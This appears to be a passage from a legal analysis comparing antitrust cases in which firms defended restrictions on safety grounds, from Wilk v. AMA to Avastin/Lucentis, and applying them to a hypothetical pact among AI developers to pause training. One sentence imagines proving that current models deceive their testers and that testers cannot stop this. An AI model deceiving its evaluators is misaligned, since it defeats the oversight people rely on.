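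This test does not directly require proof that chiropractors harm patients. The AMA could have won by showing that it held its belief honestly and on reasonable grounds, and that it had no milder way to act on it, even if the belief later turned out to be wrong. This is probably the closest American antitrust law has come to accepting a reasonable belief in place of a proven danger.

### Where the doctors' defence failed

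The second trial had no jury because the chiropractors had dropped their claim for damages. In *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n*, Judge Susan Getzendanner (1987) found that the AMA had been sincere. During the same period, it had also attacked other treatments it considered unscientific, including a supposed cancer cure called Krebiozen. She had some doubts, because the AMA later relaxed its policy on chiropractors apparently without deciding whether their methods had become scientific. She also found signs of economic motives. A member of the Committee on Quackery had wanted to tell young doctors that chiropractors were "stealing" their money. But she concluded that patient care was the AMA's dominant motive.

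The AMA did worse at showing that its concern was objectively reasonable. In the 1960s the Committee had plenty of material supporting its view, including evidence that chiropractors thought all disease had a single cause. But it also had evidence that chiropractors did better than doctors with certain problems, such as workers' back injuries. The Committee never followed up on this evidence, and Getzendanner found it "very clear" that its members' minds were closed.

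Chiropractic also changed while the boycott continued. One of the AMA's own lawyers told the court that most chiropractors had given up the single-cause theory and that the change began around 1973 to 1975. The AMA kept Principle 3 until 1980. At trial, the chairman of its board testified that some manipulation had a scientific basis and that it was not unethical to ask a chiropractor to provide it. Getzendanner found that the AMA had failed to show that its fear was reasonable throughout the boycott and as a reason to boycott the entire profession, though she did not find that the fear had been unreasonable from the start.

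Under this part of the test, failing to check therefore counts against a defendant. A group that acts on an uncertain danger may have reasonable grounds at first but lose them if it ignores new evidence. Four AI developers who stopped training larger models would have the same problem if they ignored later, reassuring results from their own safety tests.

The AMA argued on appeal that the judge had changed the question, and that it had to show only that its concern for scientific patient care was reasonable, not that its concern about chiropractic was. When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Manion, writing for the court in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), thought this reading too rigid. The question was whether the concern justified a boycott of chiropractic. Otherwise the requirement would have had little force, because hardly anyone opposes goals like scientific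 medicine or safe AI.

The AMA also failed to prove that it had no less restrictive way to protect patients. Getzendanner pointed out that medical societies had changed Americans' health habits through publicity. The AMA offered no evidence that it had tried a public campaign about chiropractic and failed, or that such a campaign was beyond its means.

### When the data do not exist

Neither Getzendanner nor the Seventh Circuit decided whether chiropractic works. Both sides wanted a ruling on this, but Getzendanner thought only a well-designed, controlled study could answer the question. Nobody had done one, although the AMA's House of Delegates had called for one in 1980.

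Getzendanner treated weak evidence from both sides with suspicion. The chiropractors wanted to use a favourable report by a New Zealand government commission that had held 78 days of public hearings. She refused to accept it as proof of its conclusions because it relied on patients' accounts and a few trials, some of them badly flawed. The AMA had an impressive study of how the plaintiffs treated common symptoms, which suggested that they improvised. There was also evidence that some chiropractors adjusted people's skulls to cure cerebral palsy. She took this evidence seriously, but it did not meet the AMA's burden of proving that its position was reasonable, so the uncertainty about chiropractic in effect counted against the AMA.

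The AMA also argued that the boycott promoted competition. Its economist, William Lynk, said that by refusing to deal with chiropractors, doctors showed patients how the two professions differed, so patients could choose better. Getzendanner rejected this as speculative because Lynk had not done or read any studies of this kind of communication and had no surveys showing that patients were confused. When the AMA appealed, Manion noted Lynk's testimony that nobody could do an empirical study of the effect, but still concluded that "there was no underlying study or data to support its theory".

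This is discouraging for anyone trying to prove an unprecedented danger. An expert may have excellent reasons for saying that nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, or how much a six-month pause would reduce it, but a court that follows *Wilk* may accept those reasons and still rule that the claim of danger is unsupported.

But Getzendanner was willing to use imperfect data from the chiropractors. Their economist found that chiropractors earned less than podiatrists and optometrists. The AMA's experts criticised the income figures, and Getzendanner agreed that they were not ideal. She relied on them anyway, partly because better figures did not exist and partly because she would have expected a nationwide boycott to reduce chiropractors' incomes. By contrast, she thought Lynk's theory defied common sense, and no data supported it.

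This suggests that AI developers would do better to prove the less surprising parts of their argument first. If they could prove that current models deceive their testers, that the testers cannot reliably stop this, and that the next models will be more capable, a judge might accept weaker evidence that this could lead to a catastrophe.

Manion acknowledged that three later Supreme Court decisions, including the one about Indiana's dentists, may cast doubt on the patient care defence itself. He didn't decide whether the defence was still good law, because the AMA had failed to prove it anyway.

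Even if the defence survives, the four developers would struggle to use it, because Doyle would presumably have called their motive a concern for the public at large.

### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth with peroxide in the early 1990s. From about 2003, salons and kiosks in shopping malls offered a similar service for much less. Dentists complained to the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners, the state agency that licenses them. By law, practising dentists held six of its eight seats. Starting in 2006, the Board sent at least 47 letters telling 29 providers and manufacturers to stop. It also wrote to eleven mall operators asking them not to rent space to the kiosks. State law allowed the Board to seek a court order or ask for a criminal prosecution, but not to issue its own orders to non-dentists.

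The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners listed the dangers in its *Respondent's Proposed Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, which it gave to the trial judge. Its dental expert, Van Haywood, thought that dentists whitened teeth more safely because of their training and professional obligations. The Board also argued that a dentist should examine the customer first, which is sensible because a dark tooth may be diseased and bleaching could hide the sign. Other dentists worried about sanitation. The Board also said that customers had been injured. About five pages of its document concern one of them, Brian Runsick, and about two cover all the others.

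The risks of teeth whitening at kiosks were mostly theoretical. The Board had no clinical evidence that kiosk customers were harmed more often than dentists' customers. The Supreme Court later noted that the FTC had a good deal of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. A few injuries at kiosks could not settle the matter, because comparing the risks also required knowing how many people used kiosks and how often dentists injured their customers.

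The Board also had to explain why the danger was particular to kiosks and salons. Ordinary shops sold whitening strips, which people used at home without supervision. Dentists, kiosks and strips all used some form of peroxide. Haywood tried to distinguish strips from kiosks, but the similarity made it harder to argue that peroxide was dangerous without a dentist.

Commissioner Rosch also noted in *Opinion of the Commission* (December 2011) that almost all the complaints to the Board came from dentists, many of whom earned money from whitening. The complaints often mentioned the kiosks' low prices but rarely mentioned harm to customers. In 2007 the Board began sending letters in response to complaints it had not investigated. Only the dentist members took part in these cases, although the hygienist and the consumer representative had the authority to do so. In 2008 the Board's chief operations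 officer told a dentist that "we are currently going forth to do battle" with the kiosks.

A regulator worried about injuries would normally want to know whether any had occurred. The Board did not have to wait for many people to be hurt to act, but an investigation would have given it some record of the danger. Without that record, it had to support its safety argument with evidence assembled largely for the trial.

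The Board's economist, David Baumer, admitted that removing the kiosks would tend to restrict supply and raise prices, which he called a matter of "Econ 101". He added that consumers might still be better off if they felt the market was safer and bought more whitening as a result. But Rosch observed in a footnote that Baumer had not offered an opinion on whether safety fears were putting customers off, and that the Board had not identified any evidence that they were. There was also no evidence that a ban on kiosks would have reassured customers.

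A tribunal can test a claim like Baumer's with surveys and sales figures, even if the injury is rare. The Board needed evidence about both teeth and what customers wanted.

According to the FTC (2011), the administrative law judge found after a trial that the Board had no valid procompetitive justification. The Commission unanimously agreed, under both a quick look and the full rule of reason. Rosch also cited a 1941 Supreme Court decision against clothing makers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court said that even if copying was unlawful, the makers could not join together to suppress it themselves. By the same reasoning, the Board's dentists could not excuse their campaign by saying that the kiosks were breaking the state's dental law.

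The later appeals were mostly about whether antitrust law applied to the Board at all, since it generally does not apply to the acts of a state. On May 31, 2013, the Fourth Circuit, whose region includes North Carolina, ruled for the FTC. The National Law Review explained that a board does not count as the state if it is controlled by people in the market it regulates and not actively supervised by the state. One of the judges, quoted in Dentistry Today's *Teeth Whitening Permitted by Nondentists in North Carolina*, had "little confidence" that the state itself, rather than a group of private dentists, had chosen this restriction. But the judge thought the record did show some risk from kiosk staff, so the legislature might reasonably have banned them. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to three (Michael Doyle, *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening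 business*, 2015).

### Security on the iPhone

Apple had much better evidence, and a better argument about whom it was protecting. When Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020, iPhone owners could install apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple checked each app using software and human reviewers, and took a commission of up to 30 percent on many sales. Epic wanted to offer its own store. Apple replied that apps from elsewhere would expose its customers to malicious software, fraud and theft of their personal data.

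The danger in some ways resembled those in the health cases. Most apps are harmless, so any one download carries little risk, but a single bad app can do serious damage. After a 16-day trial in 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted security as a justification for the restriction, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that part of the ruling in 2023.

Nobody doubted that malicious apps existed. They had already attacked users of Android phones and ordinary computers, which allow software from many sources. The experts disagreed about how much the App Store added to the iPhone's other defences. Epic's expert thought most of the protection came from the operating system, which can, for example, stop one app from reading another's data. Apple's expert answered that an operating system can't do much about an app that tricks the user into handing over a password. A human reviewer might notice the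 trick, or ask why a simple game needs access to medical records. The judge accepted that human review added protection, although nobody had calculated exactly how many attacks it prevented.

The judge distrusted part of Apple's evidence. Its head of software testified that Mac computers, which can run apps from outside Apple's store, had far more malicious software than iPhones. But he had said before the trial that he had no data comparing iPhone apps with the outside Mac apps that Apple had scanned. The judge suspected him of "stretching the truth". Apple's claim still succeeded because it had enough other support, whereas the Board of Dental Examiners had less evidence for its claim.

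Apple also had evidence that the protection mattered to its customers, which was the kind of evidence missing in North Carolina. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of users in most countries said security and privacy were important when they bought a device. Even Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, testified that he chose an iPhone partly for this reason.

The Ninth Circuit treated security as a feature that distinguished the iPhone from its competitors. The restriction let customers choose between a closed, more secure iPhone and an Android phone that gave them more freedom. The dentists and the engineers, by contrast, had tried to remove a choice because they thought customers would use it badly.

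Epic proposed a less restrictive alternative based on the Mac, in which Apple would check apps but other companies could distribute them. The Ninth Circuit held that Epic had not proved this would work virtually as well without costing Apple significantly more. For instance, Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for the extra human review. In *Wilk*, by contrast, the AMA had to prove that no less restrictive measure would have been adequate. If Apple had had the same burden, it might well have struggled to explain why a system it already used on its own computers was not good enough for its phones.

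### Why Apple won

Past incidents helped Apple, but they don't fully explain the result, because the Board of Dental Examiners also had evidence of injured customers and lost. Apple's incidents were more useful because they had happened on systems without the same restriction, which allowed a comparison. The four AI developers cannot compare a world with a catastrophe to one without it, but they could compare smaller things, such as how often models misbehave after a rushed safety review and after a longer one.

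Records from the time also favoured Apple. In October 2007, before the App Store existed, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote publicly that the company wanted to let in outside developers while protecting iPhone users from viruses, malware and privacy attacks. That made it hard to argue that Apple had invented the security concern for litigation. But the AMA had also been sincere for many years, so evidence of sincerity can at most stop a court from dismissing the danger as a pretext.

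Apple's restriction fitted the danger more closely than the others because its reviewers looked at each app and could reject the bad ones. The AMA condemned a whole profession, including its effective treatments. The developers' contract has the same weakness as the AMA's boycott, because it stops the training of every larger model regardless of test results.

Apple was protecting the people who bought its phones, and this probably mattered more than the amount of evidence. If the Indiana dentists had found a hundred patients who lost treatment because of an x-ray review, their factual case would have been much stronger, but they would still have been withholding information that their customers wanted. Apple, by contrast, could present its restriction as part of what its customers were paying for.

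Apple was also a single company designing its own product, whereas the dentists and doctors had joined with their competitors, as the four AI developers do in their contract. This difference makes it hard to say how much the losing defendants would have gained from better evidence.

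## What do European and British tribunals require?

Apple won partly because Epic had to prove that a less restrictive system would protect iPhone owners just as well. Under the European rules on agreements between firms, a firm that wants to keep a restriction must prove that no such system exists. Article 2 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 requires whoever challenges an agreement to prove that it restricts competition. The firm must then prove that the agreement meets all four conditions for exemption under Article 101(3): it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions and leaves enough competition in the market. The UK's Competition Act 1998 divides the burden in the same way.

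The four AI developers would soon have to rely on the exemption, because their contract looks like a restriction by object. They might first argue that the prohibition does not apply to it. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because the rule served the proper practice of law and went no further than reasonably necessary. But in 2023, in a case about a proposed breakaway football competition called the Super League, the CJEU said that this argument is not available for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

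Until 2004, firms could send an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption in advance. Now they must decide for themselves whether an agreement qualifies and defend that decision if somebody challenges it. The developers would therefore need their evidence before they stopped training, and they would not know which authority or court might examine it.

### Benefits that lie in the future

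The leading EU case on proof also concerned a future benefit. In 1998 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline began charging wholesalers in Spain more for medicines they would export than for medicines Spanish patients would use. It said that exports were reducing profits it would otherwise spend on research. The Commission refused an exemption, but in 2009 the CJEU agreed with a lower court that the Commission had not examined the company's argument properly.

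A firm must show "appreciable objective advantages" that compensate for the harm to competition (CJEU, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). An advantage to the firms themselves is not enough. The Commission may rely on forecasts and can accept an advantage if the evidence convinces it that the advantage is "sufficiently likely" (CJEU, quoted by the competition law blog Chilling Competition, 2009). The blog interprets the judgment as requiring proof on the balance of probabilities, 51 to 49, rather than beyond reasonable doubt. The CJEU added that a firm's evidence can be strong enough to oblige the other side to answer it.

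The developers would therefore want to define their advantage as a lower chance of catastrophe, because a reduction in risk can be likely even when the catastrophe itself is not. GlaxoSmithKline's claim was also about chances, since most research into new medicines fails and extra money only makes success more likely. The CJEU had no reason to discuss this, but a tribunal that counts extra research as an advantage would find it hard to ignore a lower risk just because the catastrophe is unlikely.

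### Evidence, not just theory

British courts have been stricter about the kind of evidence a firm must bring. When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the shopper's bank and passes most of it on to the shop. Sainsbury's and other retailers sued Visa and Mastercard over the default level of this fee. The card companies replied that the fees paid for benefits, such as letting banks encourage people to use cards, which saved shops the cost of handling cash. To test that claim, a court needs to know how many shoppers would have used a card anyway.

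UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the Court of Appeal required Visa and Mastercard to provide "robust and cogent" evidence, including facts and empirical data. *Order almost restored*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, traces this approach to the Commission's 2007 decision against Mastercard and explains that economic theory alone was not enough. Visa and Mastercard appealed, and according to Travers Smith, another law firm, they argued that the requirement was stricter than the normal civil standard of proof. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument because weighing a restriction's harm against its benefits is an "inherently empirical" exercise.

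The ruling concerns what a firm must bring to court, so in principle a judge still has to be only 51 percent sure. In practice, it makes the risk of something unprecedented much harder to prove. The argument that rivalry makes AI developers careless is, by itself, economic theory. The developers would have to add facts, such as company records of safety problems that staff found before a launch and had no time to fix. These records would support the claim that rushing is dangerous, but would still be little evidence of a risk of mass death.

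Slides from a Competition Law Association event describe two other parts of the decisions that would cause problems for the developers. The card companies had to justify the level of the fee, not just its existence. The developers would likewise have to explain why they need six months rather than three. Visa also failed to excuse a loss to shops by pointing to gains for cardholders, because the "fair share" condition requires that the group of consumers a restriction harms end up no worse off.

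### Whose safety counts

The AI developers' customers lose six months of better products, so the contract must leave them no worse off overall. They benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could kill them too. As in an American court, the difficulty is how to treat the benefit to everyone else.

The Commission has dealt with a similar problem in environmental cases. Its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), usually called the Horizontal Guidelines, cover cooperation between competitors and include a new chapter on sustainability, which recognises three kinds of benefit. First, a product may work better or cost less to run for its user. Second, a customer may value a product for what it does for others. Morrison Foerster's *Legal Certainty for Companies* (2023) gives the example of people who pay more for organic meat because they care about animals.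 Third, "collective benefits" reach a wider part of society whether or not customers value them.

Collective benefits count only if they are significant and the people who receive them include, or substantially overlap with, the customers in the market. Simmons & Simmons, in *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*, calls this a "narrow window". Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of the benefit can count, but someone in Europe who buys a shirt gains little from cleaner water near a distant cotton field. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) observes that benefits outside the market still play a very minor role, which disappointed people who had hoped for rules closer to Austria's more generous approach.

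A worldwide catastrophe passes the overlap test more easily than most environmental harms because it would reach every customer. But under the guidelines, a tribunal would count only the benefit to those customers. That would remove much of the apparent strength of the developers' case, which draws on the common argument that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth a great deal because it protects billions of people now and all the generations that would follow them.

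The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further on climate change. Its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets firms count the benefits of a climate change agreement to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. The authority justified this on the ground that climate change is an exceptional threat. AI developers could argue that AI poses an exceptional threat too, but the guidance allows this treatment only for climate change agreements.

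### The price of a cleaner washing machine

Two European cases show what it takes to prove a benefit to society at large. In 1997 CECED, the association of European appliance makers, asked the Commission to approve an agreement about washing machines. The EU grades washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The participating manufacturers, who held about 90 percent of the market, promised to stop making and importing nearly all machines in classes D to G. Those classes made up 10 to 11 percent of sales in 1997, and the ban would remove almost 63 percent of the models offered in 1995.

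The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) treats this as a restriction by object, because the manufacturers gave up competing on an important feature and customers lost the cheapest machines. The Commission granted an exemption anyway. (The date in the title must be a misprint, since the decision cites a regulation from June 1999. An EESC (2004) document puts the decision a year later, on January 24, 2000.)

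Making a more efficient machine cost manufacturers an extra €6.30 to €60, or 1.2 to 11.5 percent of the average selling price. The Commission weighed this cost against two benefits. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and the average machine lasted 12 years. Everyone would also get cleaner air because power stations would burn less fuel.

CECED estimated that by 2010 the agreement would cut emissions by 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The Commission valued these cuts using "external costs", meaning the damage that pollution does to people other than the polluter. Its values per tonne were €41 to €61 for carbon dioxide, €4,000 to €7,000 for sulphur dioxide and €3,000 to €5,000 for nitrous oxide. The Commission did not publish a total, but multiplying the tonnages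 by these values gives about €230 million to €360 million, more than half of it from carbon dioxide. It said that, on reasonable assumptions, the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

These prices were uncertain because nobody knew exactly how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide would do, and the Commission noted in a footnote that later research might change the estimates. But the ratio was so large that the benefit would still have exceeded the cost if the true prices had been a fifth of the Commission's. The Commission thought the environmental benefit alone would have given consumers a fair share, which would have been a bolder claim if buyers had not also got their money back.

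The Commission also asked what would have happened without the agreement. Washing machines' energy use had fallen by 40 percent between 1978 and 1994. At that rate, a 20 percent improvement would have taken eight years, and the agreement promised it in four. The Commission considered whether cheaper washing would lead people to wash more often and cancel the gain, but thought this unlikely. The developers would also have to compare outcomes with and without their agreement, but they would have no sixteen-year trend to extend.

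The manufacturers had to show that no milder measure would work. The Commission considered an industry-wide target that left each firm free to choose how to contribute, but rejected it because big retailers could keep ordering the cheap, inefficient machines. Information campaigns would also fall short, since buyers do not take into account the harm their electricity use does to others. An existing EU label rewarded the best machines but did nothing about the worst. The argument about information campaigns would be useful to AI developers. A business that buys a risky model bears only a tiny part of the danger, so telling it about the risk may not change what it buys.

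The Commission found that enough competition remained even though the parties to the agreement eventually held about 95 percent of the market. The manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and technical features, and they could choose how to meet the efficiency standard. This finding would help the four developers with the last condition of Article 101(3), because it shows that a high combined share does not automatically rule out an exemption. But the developers' contract leaves them less to compete over, because for six months none of them could win customers with a better model, which is a large part of how AI firms compete.

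### The coal plants

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, reached the opposite result. Four energy companies planned to close five coal-fired power stations from the 1980s, which had about 10 percent of the country's generating capacity, as part of a national energy accord between employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. The industry association asked ACM for its opinion. Lexgo's *Dutch Competition Authority concludes that elements in the Dutch Energy Agreement violate* reports that ACM announced a provisional view against the closures on September 26, 2013, and calls the case a rare, perhaps unique, example of an authority quantifying both sides of the Article 101(3) assessment.

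ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* calculates that the closures would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9 percent, costing Dutch users an average of €75 million a year from 2016 to 2021. Over the same period, the closures would prevent average annual emissions of 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 1,500 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, 2,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 100 tonnes of fine particles. ACM counted no effects after 2021 because the plants would have closed by then anyway for commercial reasons.

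ACM valued the pollutants with "shadow prices", which economists use for things that nobody buys or sells. National ceilings already limited nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so closing the plants would let the country avoid other measures to stay below them. ACM used the cost of those measures as the price. Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM estimated the harm they caused, mostly to health and life expectancy.

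| | Washing machines (European Commission) | Coal plants (ACM) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, per tonne | €41–61 | Not counted |
| Sulphur dioxide, per tonne | €4,000–7,000 | €5,400 |
| Nitrous oxide, per tonne | €3,000–5,000 | Not considered |
| Nitrogen oxides, per tonne | Not considered | €9,400 |
| Fine particles, per tonne | Not considered | €44,300 |
| Result | Benefits over seven times the extra purchase cost | Benefits of about €30 million a year against costs of €75 million |

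The result depended on whether ACM counted the carbon dioxide. At the prices the Commission used in the washing-machine case, 4.7 million tonnes would have been worth between about €190 million and €290 million a year, far more than the rise in electricity bills. ACM left it out because the EU had since introduced a trading system that caps total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. If the Dutch plants closed, other companies could use their permits, so ACM said in a public statement that emissions would be "merely transferred elsewhere".

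ACM accepted that carbon dioxide is harmful and that the plants would emit less of it, but it gave the companies no credit because total emissions would stay the same. The emissions cap guaranteed that others would emit what the plants did not. The four developers would lose in the same way if other companies trained the larger models instead. AI has no such cap, so the developers would have more room to argue that this wouldn't happen. They would need evidence about how far behind the other companies are and whether those companies can get enough chips.

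The energy companies claimed several indirect benefits. They said they would invest in offshore wind farms only if the closures went ahead. Ecorys, a consultancy working for their association, added that higher electricity prices would make wind and solar power less dependent on subsidies and save the government €18 million a year. ACM replied that a benefit must follow directly from the agreement, and that €18 million would not close a gap of €45 million. The association also suggested that the closures might lower permit prices and so lead the EU to issue fewer permits later, but ACM called this too uncertain to count.

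The companies also challenged ACM's assumptions about fuel prices, shadow prices and when the plants would otherwise have closed. ACM agreed that such forecasts have margins of error and could be wrong in either direction. But it refused to resolve the uncertainty in the companies' favour, because they had to prove that they met the conditions. ACM's opinion was informal, and it commissioned its own calculations rather than leaving the companies to supply all the evidence. Its answer on uncertainty still follows directly from the burden of proof, and any European authority could give the same answer to the four developers.

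The opinion was unpopular, and Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, responded to the critics in a newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He identified two main complaints, that ACM should have judged the whole accord and that it had undervalued the benefits. ACM's analysis had already addressed the first by explaining that the companies had chosen to include the closures in the accord, so they had to make sure that this part was lawful. AI developers who make a slowdown part of a larger safety pact, with benefits spread across its other promises, should expect the same treatment.

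In both cases, scientists had measured how much pollution a power station produces and what it does to people, so the tribunals knew the number of tonnes and could argue about the price per tonne. Economists also put prices on lives, so a tribunal could find a figure for the value of avoiding mass death. It would have much more trouble finding out how much the contract reduces the risk of those deaths.

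### Who may act on a danger

Nobody in these two cases disputed that dirty air is harmful. When the danger itself is in doubt, the precautionary principle sometimes allows public authorities to err on the side of caution, but the European courts have given private companies much less freedom to do so.

Hilti, a company from Liechtenstein, makes nail guns that use explosive cartridges to drive nails into hard materials. Two small British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti used its dominant position to make it hard for customers to buy its cartridges without also buying its nails. The Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus, the EU's accounting currency at the time. Hilti said it had been protecting users, because its rivals' nails were unsafe.

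The EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence in *Hilti v Commission* (1991) without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. British authorities could already enforce laws that punished the sale of dangerous products, but Hilti had never asked them to rule on the nails. The court said that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to get rid of products that it considers, "rightly or wrongly", to be dangerous.

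Hilti's failure to contact the authorities also made its concern look less sincere, much as the North Carolina dentists' failure to investigate injuries had weakened theirs. But under the court's reasoning, even a sincere company with good evidence would have lost, because it should have taken its concern to the authorities. The American decision against the engineers is similar, since they also should have taken their fears to the government.

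The reasoning depends on an authority being able to act. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models, so a tribunal could ask the four developers why they did not report the danger to it. They might have a good answer, such as that the Commission cannot order rivals around the world to pause together. *Hilti* is also easier to distinguish if the developers hold back only their own models. It would apply much more directly if they agreed to refuse computing power to a fifth developer they considered reckless.

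### A cancer drug in the eye

In *Hilti* the court avoided the scientific question. The question was harder to avoid in the European cases about the drugs Avastin and Lucentis, because the alleged offence consisted largely of what companies had said about an uncertain danger.

The American company Genentech developed both Avastin and Lucentis. Roche, which owns Genentech, sells Avastin in Europe as a cancer treatment. Novartis sells Lucentis under a licence from Genentech to treat eye diseases, including wet age-related macular degeneration, which can destroy central vision. Doctors noticed that cancer patients who took Avastin sometimes saw better afterwards. They began dividing it into small doses and injecting it into the eye, although no regulator had authorised that use and Roche never applied for approval. In *L'Autorité sanctionne les 3 laboratoires Novartis, Roche et Genentech* (2020),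 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, described Avastin as thirty times cheaper than Lucentis.

Roche and Genentech earned money from Lucentis through the licence, and Novartis lost revenue whenever a patient received Avastin for an eye disease. Novartis also held a third of the votes in Roche's parent company.

In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined Roche and Novartis more than €180 million in total. It found that they had agreed to exaggerate the dangers of using Avastin in the eye, so that doctors would choose Lucentis. The companies appealed, and Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, put several questions to the CJEU.

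In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (2018), scientists were still debating whether Avastin was as safe as Lucentis. The companies had a plausible reason for concern, since Avastin was not designed for the eye and dividing a drug into smaller doses can contaminate it. The CJEU nevertheless held that two companies restrict competition by object if they agree to spread misleading information about a competing product's side effects, at a time of scientific uncertainty, in order to reduce competition from it. An authority need not prove that the information led any doctor to change a prescription.

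According to EUbusiness, the CJEU also said that for such information to be misleading, its purpose must be to confuse the Commission and the European Medicines Agency, which supervises medicines in the EU, and to heighten the public's perception of the risk while the science is uncertain. Roche and Novartis could therefore have lost without saying anything that scientists had proved false. The CJEU left the Italian courts to decide whether the information met this test.

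Who gave the warning also mattered. EU law requires the company that holds a medicine's authorisation to report new evidence about its risks. The law firm Steptoe explains that only Roche had this duty for Avastin, because it held the authorisation. Novartis's involvement in warning about a competitor's product therefore suggested that the companies had a purpose other than patients' safety.

The companies could not rely on Article 101(3) either, because it requires every restriction to be indispensable, and spreading misleading information can never be indispensable. In such a case, a tribunal therefore never weighs the claimed health benefit against the harm to competition. Italy's Council of State upheld the fines in 2019.

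One objection to this approach is that early warnings always come when the evidence is uncertain, and often from people who stand to gain, so a company that knows something troubling about a rival's medicine might stay silent for fear of a fine. But companies can still report what they know and how sure they are. Uncertainty also makes it easy to exaggerate, because nobody can refute the claim yet, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may switch drugs because of a rumour.

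### The French case

The French authority dealt with similar conduct under a different rule, Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. In 2020 it fined the three companies €444 million. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une sanction record prononcée contre Novartis et Roche annulée en appel* reported that Novartis's share was €385 million. The authority accused Novartis of disparaging Avastin to eye doctors between 2008 and 2013. It also accused all three companies of alarming public authorities about Avastin, and Roche of delaying a study that compared the two drugs.

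The Paris Court of Appeal overturned the whole decision in February 2023. It relied partly on a French law that took effect at the end of 2011, after an unrelated medicine prescribed for an unauthorised use had seriously harmed patients. The law barred doctors from prescribing a drug for an unauthorised use if a suitable authorised drug existed. The court concluded that from then on Avastin could not lawfully compete with Lucentis, so the companies could not have harmed competition between the two drugs.

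For the earlier years, the court relied on freedom of expression. It said a company may discredit a rival's product if it speaks about a matter of public interest, has a sufficient factual basis and expresses itself with some restraint. Novartis had told doctors that Lucentis had an authorisation for this eye disease and Avastin did not, which was true. Studies at the time also pointed to additional side effects from Avastin. The court found nothing false in what Novartis said, thought its tone neutral, and did not consider it relevant that Novartis was defending its sales.

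In its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, overturned most of the Paris judgment. It held that the earlier court had used the wrong test, because whether a dominant company has abused its position depends only on competition law. A statement can be abusive even if it has a factual basis and a restrained tone. If the company invokes freedom of expression, a court must make sure that any penalty respects that freedom.

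The Cour de cassation said the Paris court should have asked whether Novartis was trying to keep doctors from using Avastin. Like the CJEU, it stressed that Novartis had no duty to report on Avastin's safety. Intent to harm competition cannot by itself prove an abuse, but a court must take it into account.

It agreed that the 2011 law had barred doctors from prescribing Avastin for this disease. But Avastin might still have been a potential competitor. Novartis saw it as one, and studies were finding that the two drugs worked equally well, with no significant difference in serious risks. A further law in December 2012 created a way for the authorities to recommend Avastin temporarily if this would save the health insurance system a great deal of money.

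The part of the judgment about Roche is the most relevant to scientific uncertainty. In February 2008 the French medicines regulator asked Roche for samples of Avastin for a trial called GEFAL, which would test whether Avastin preserved patients' sight as well as Lucentis did. Roche took 16 months to deliver them. The Paris court thought the delay was harmless because, even without it, the results would have come out only after the 2011 law took effect. The Cour de cassation told it to consider what the delay could have done to competition at the time, whatever happened later. A company that benefits from doubt about a rival product's safety therefore takes a legal risk if it holds up research that could resolve the doubt.

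AI developers are in a comparable position, because outside researchers often cannot study their models properly without their help. If the four developers justified their contract by saying nobody knows whether larger models are safe, while refusing outsiders the access needed to find out, a tribunal could hold the refusal against them.

The Cour de cassation sent the case back to the Paris Court of Appeal to be heard by a differently composed panel. Van Bael & Bellis, in *French Supreme Court Reinstates €444 Million Fines on Novartis, Roche and Genentech* (2025), reported that the ruling revived the authority's decision for the time being. Novartis said it might have to pay, according to MLex's *Novartis says top French court annulled its antitrust victory in Lucentis case* (2025). The Cour de cassation told the Paris court which questions to ask, but did not find that the companies had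 abused their position.

### Why similar warnings had different results

The Italian and French cases involved the same drugs, the same companies and much the same message to doctors. The Italian authority accused Roche and Novartis of a secret understanding between competitors, which is suspicious even before anyone examines the science. The main charge in France concerned Novartis's own campaign. Even a dominant company has more freedom to talk about its competitors' products when it acts alone, so the French authority had to show that this campaign went too far.

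The Paris court also examined the warnings one statement at a time. Avastin did lack authorisation for use in the eye, but a doctor who hears this repeatedly, along with reminders about legal liability, may conclude that Avastin is dangerous, which was much less certain. The CJEU's test concerns the impression a campaign is meant to create. The Cour de cassation brought French law closer to that test by sending the case back to the Paris court to consider Novartis's purpose.

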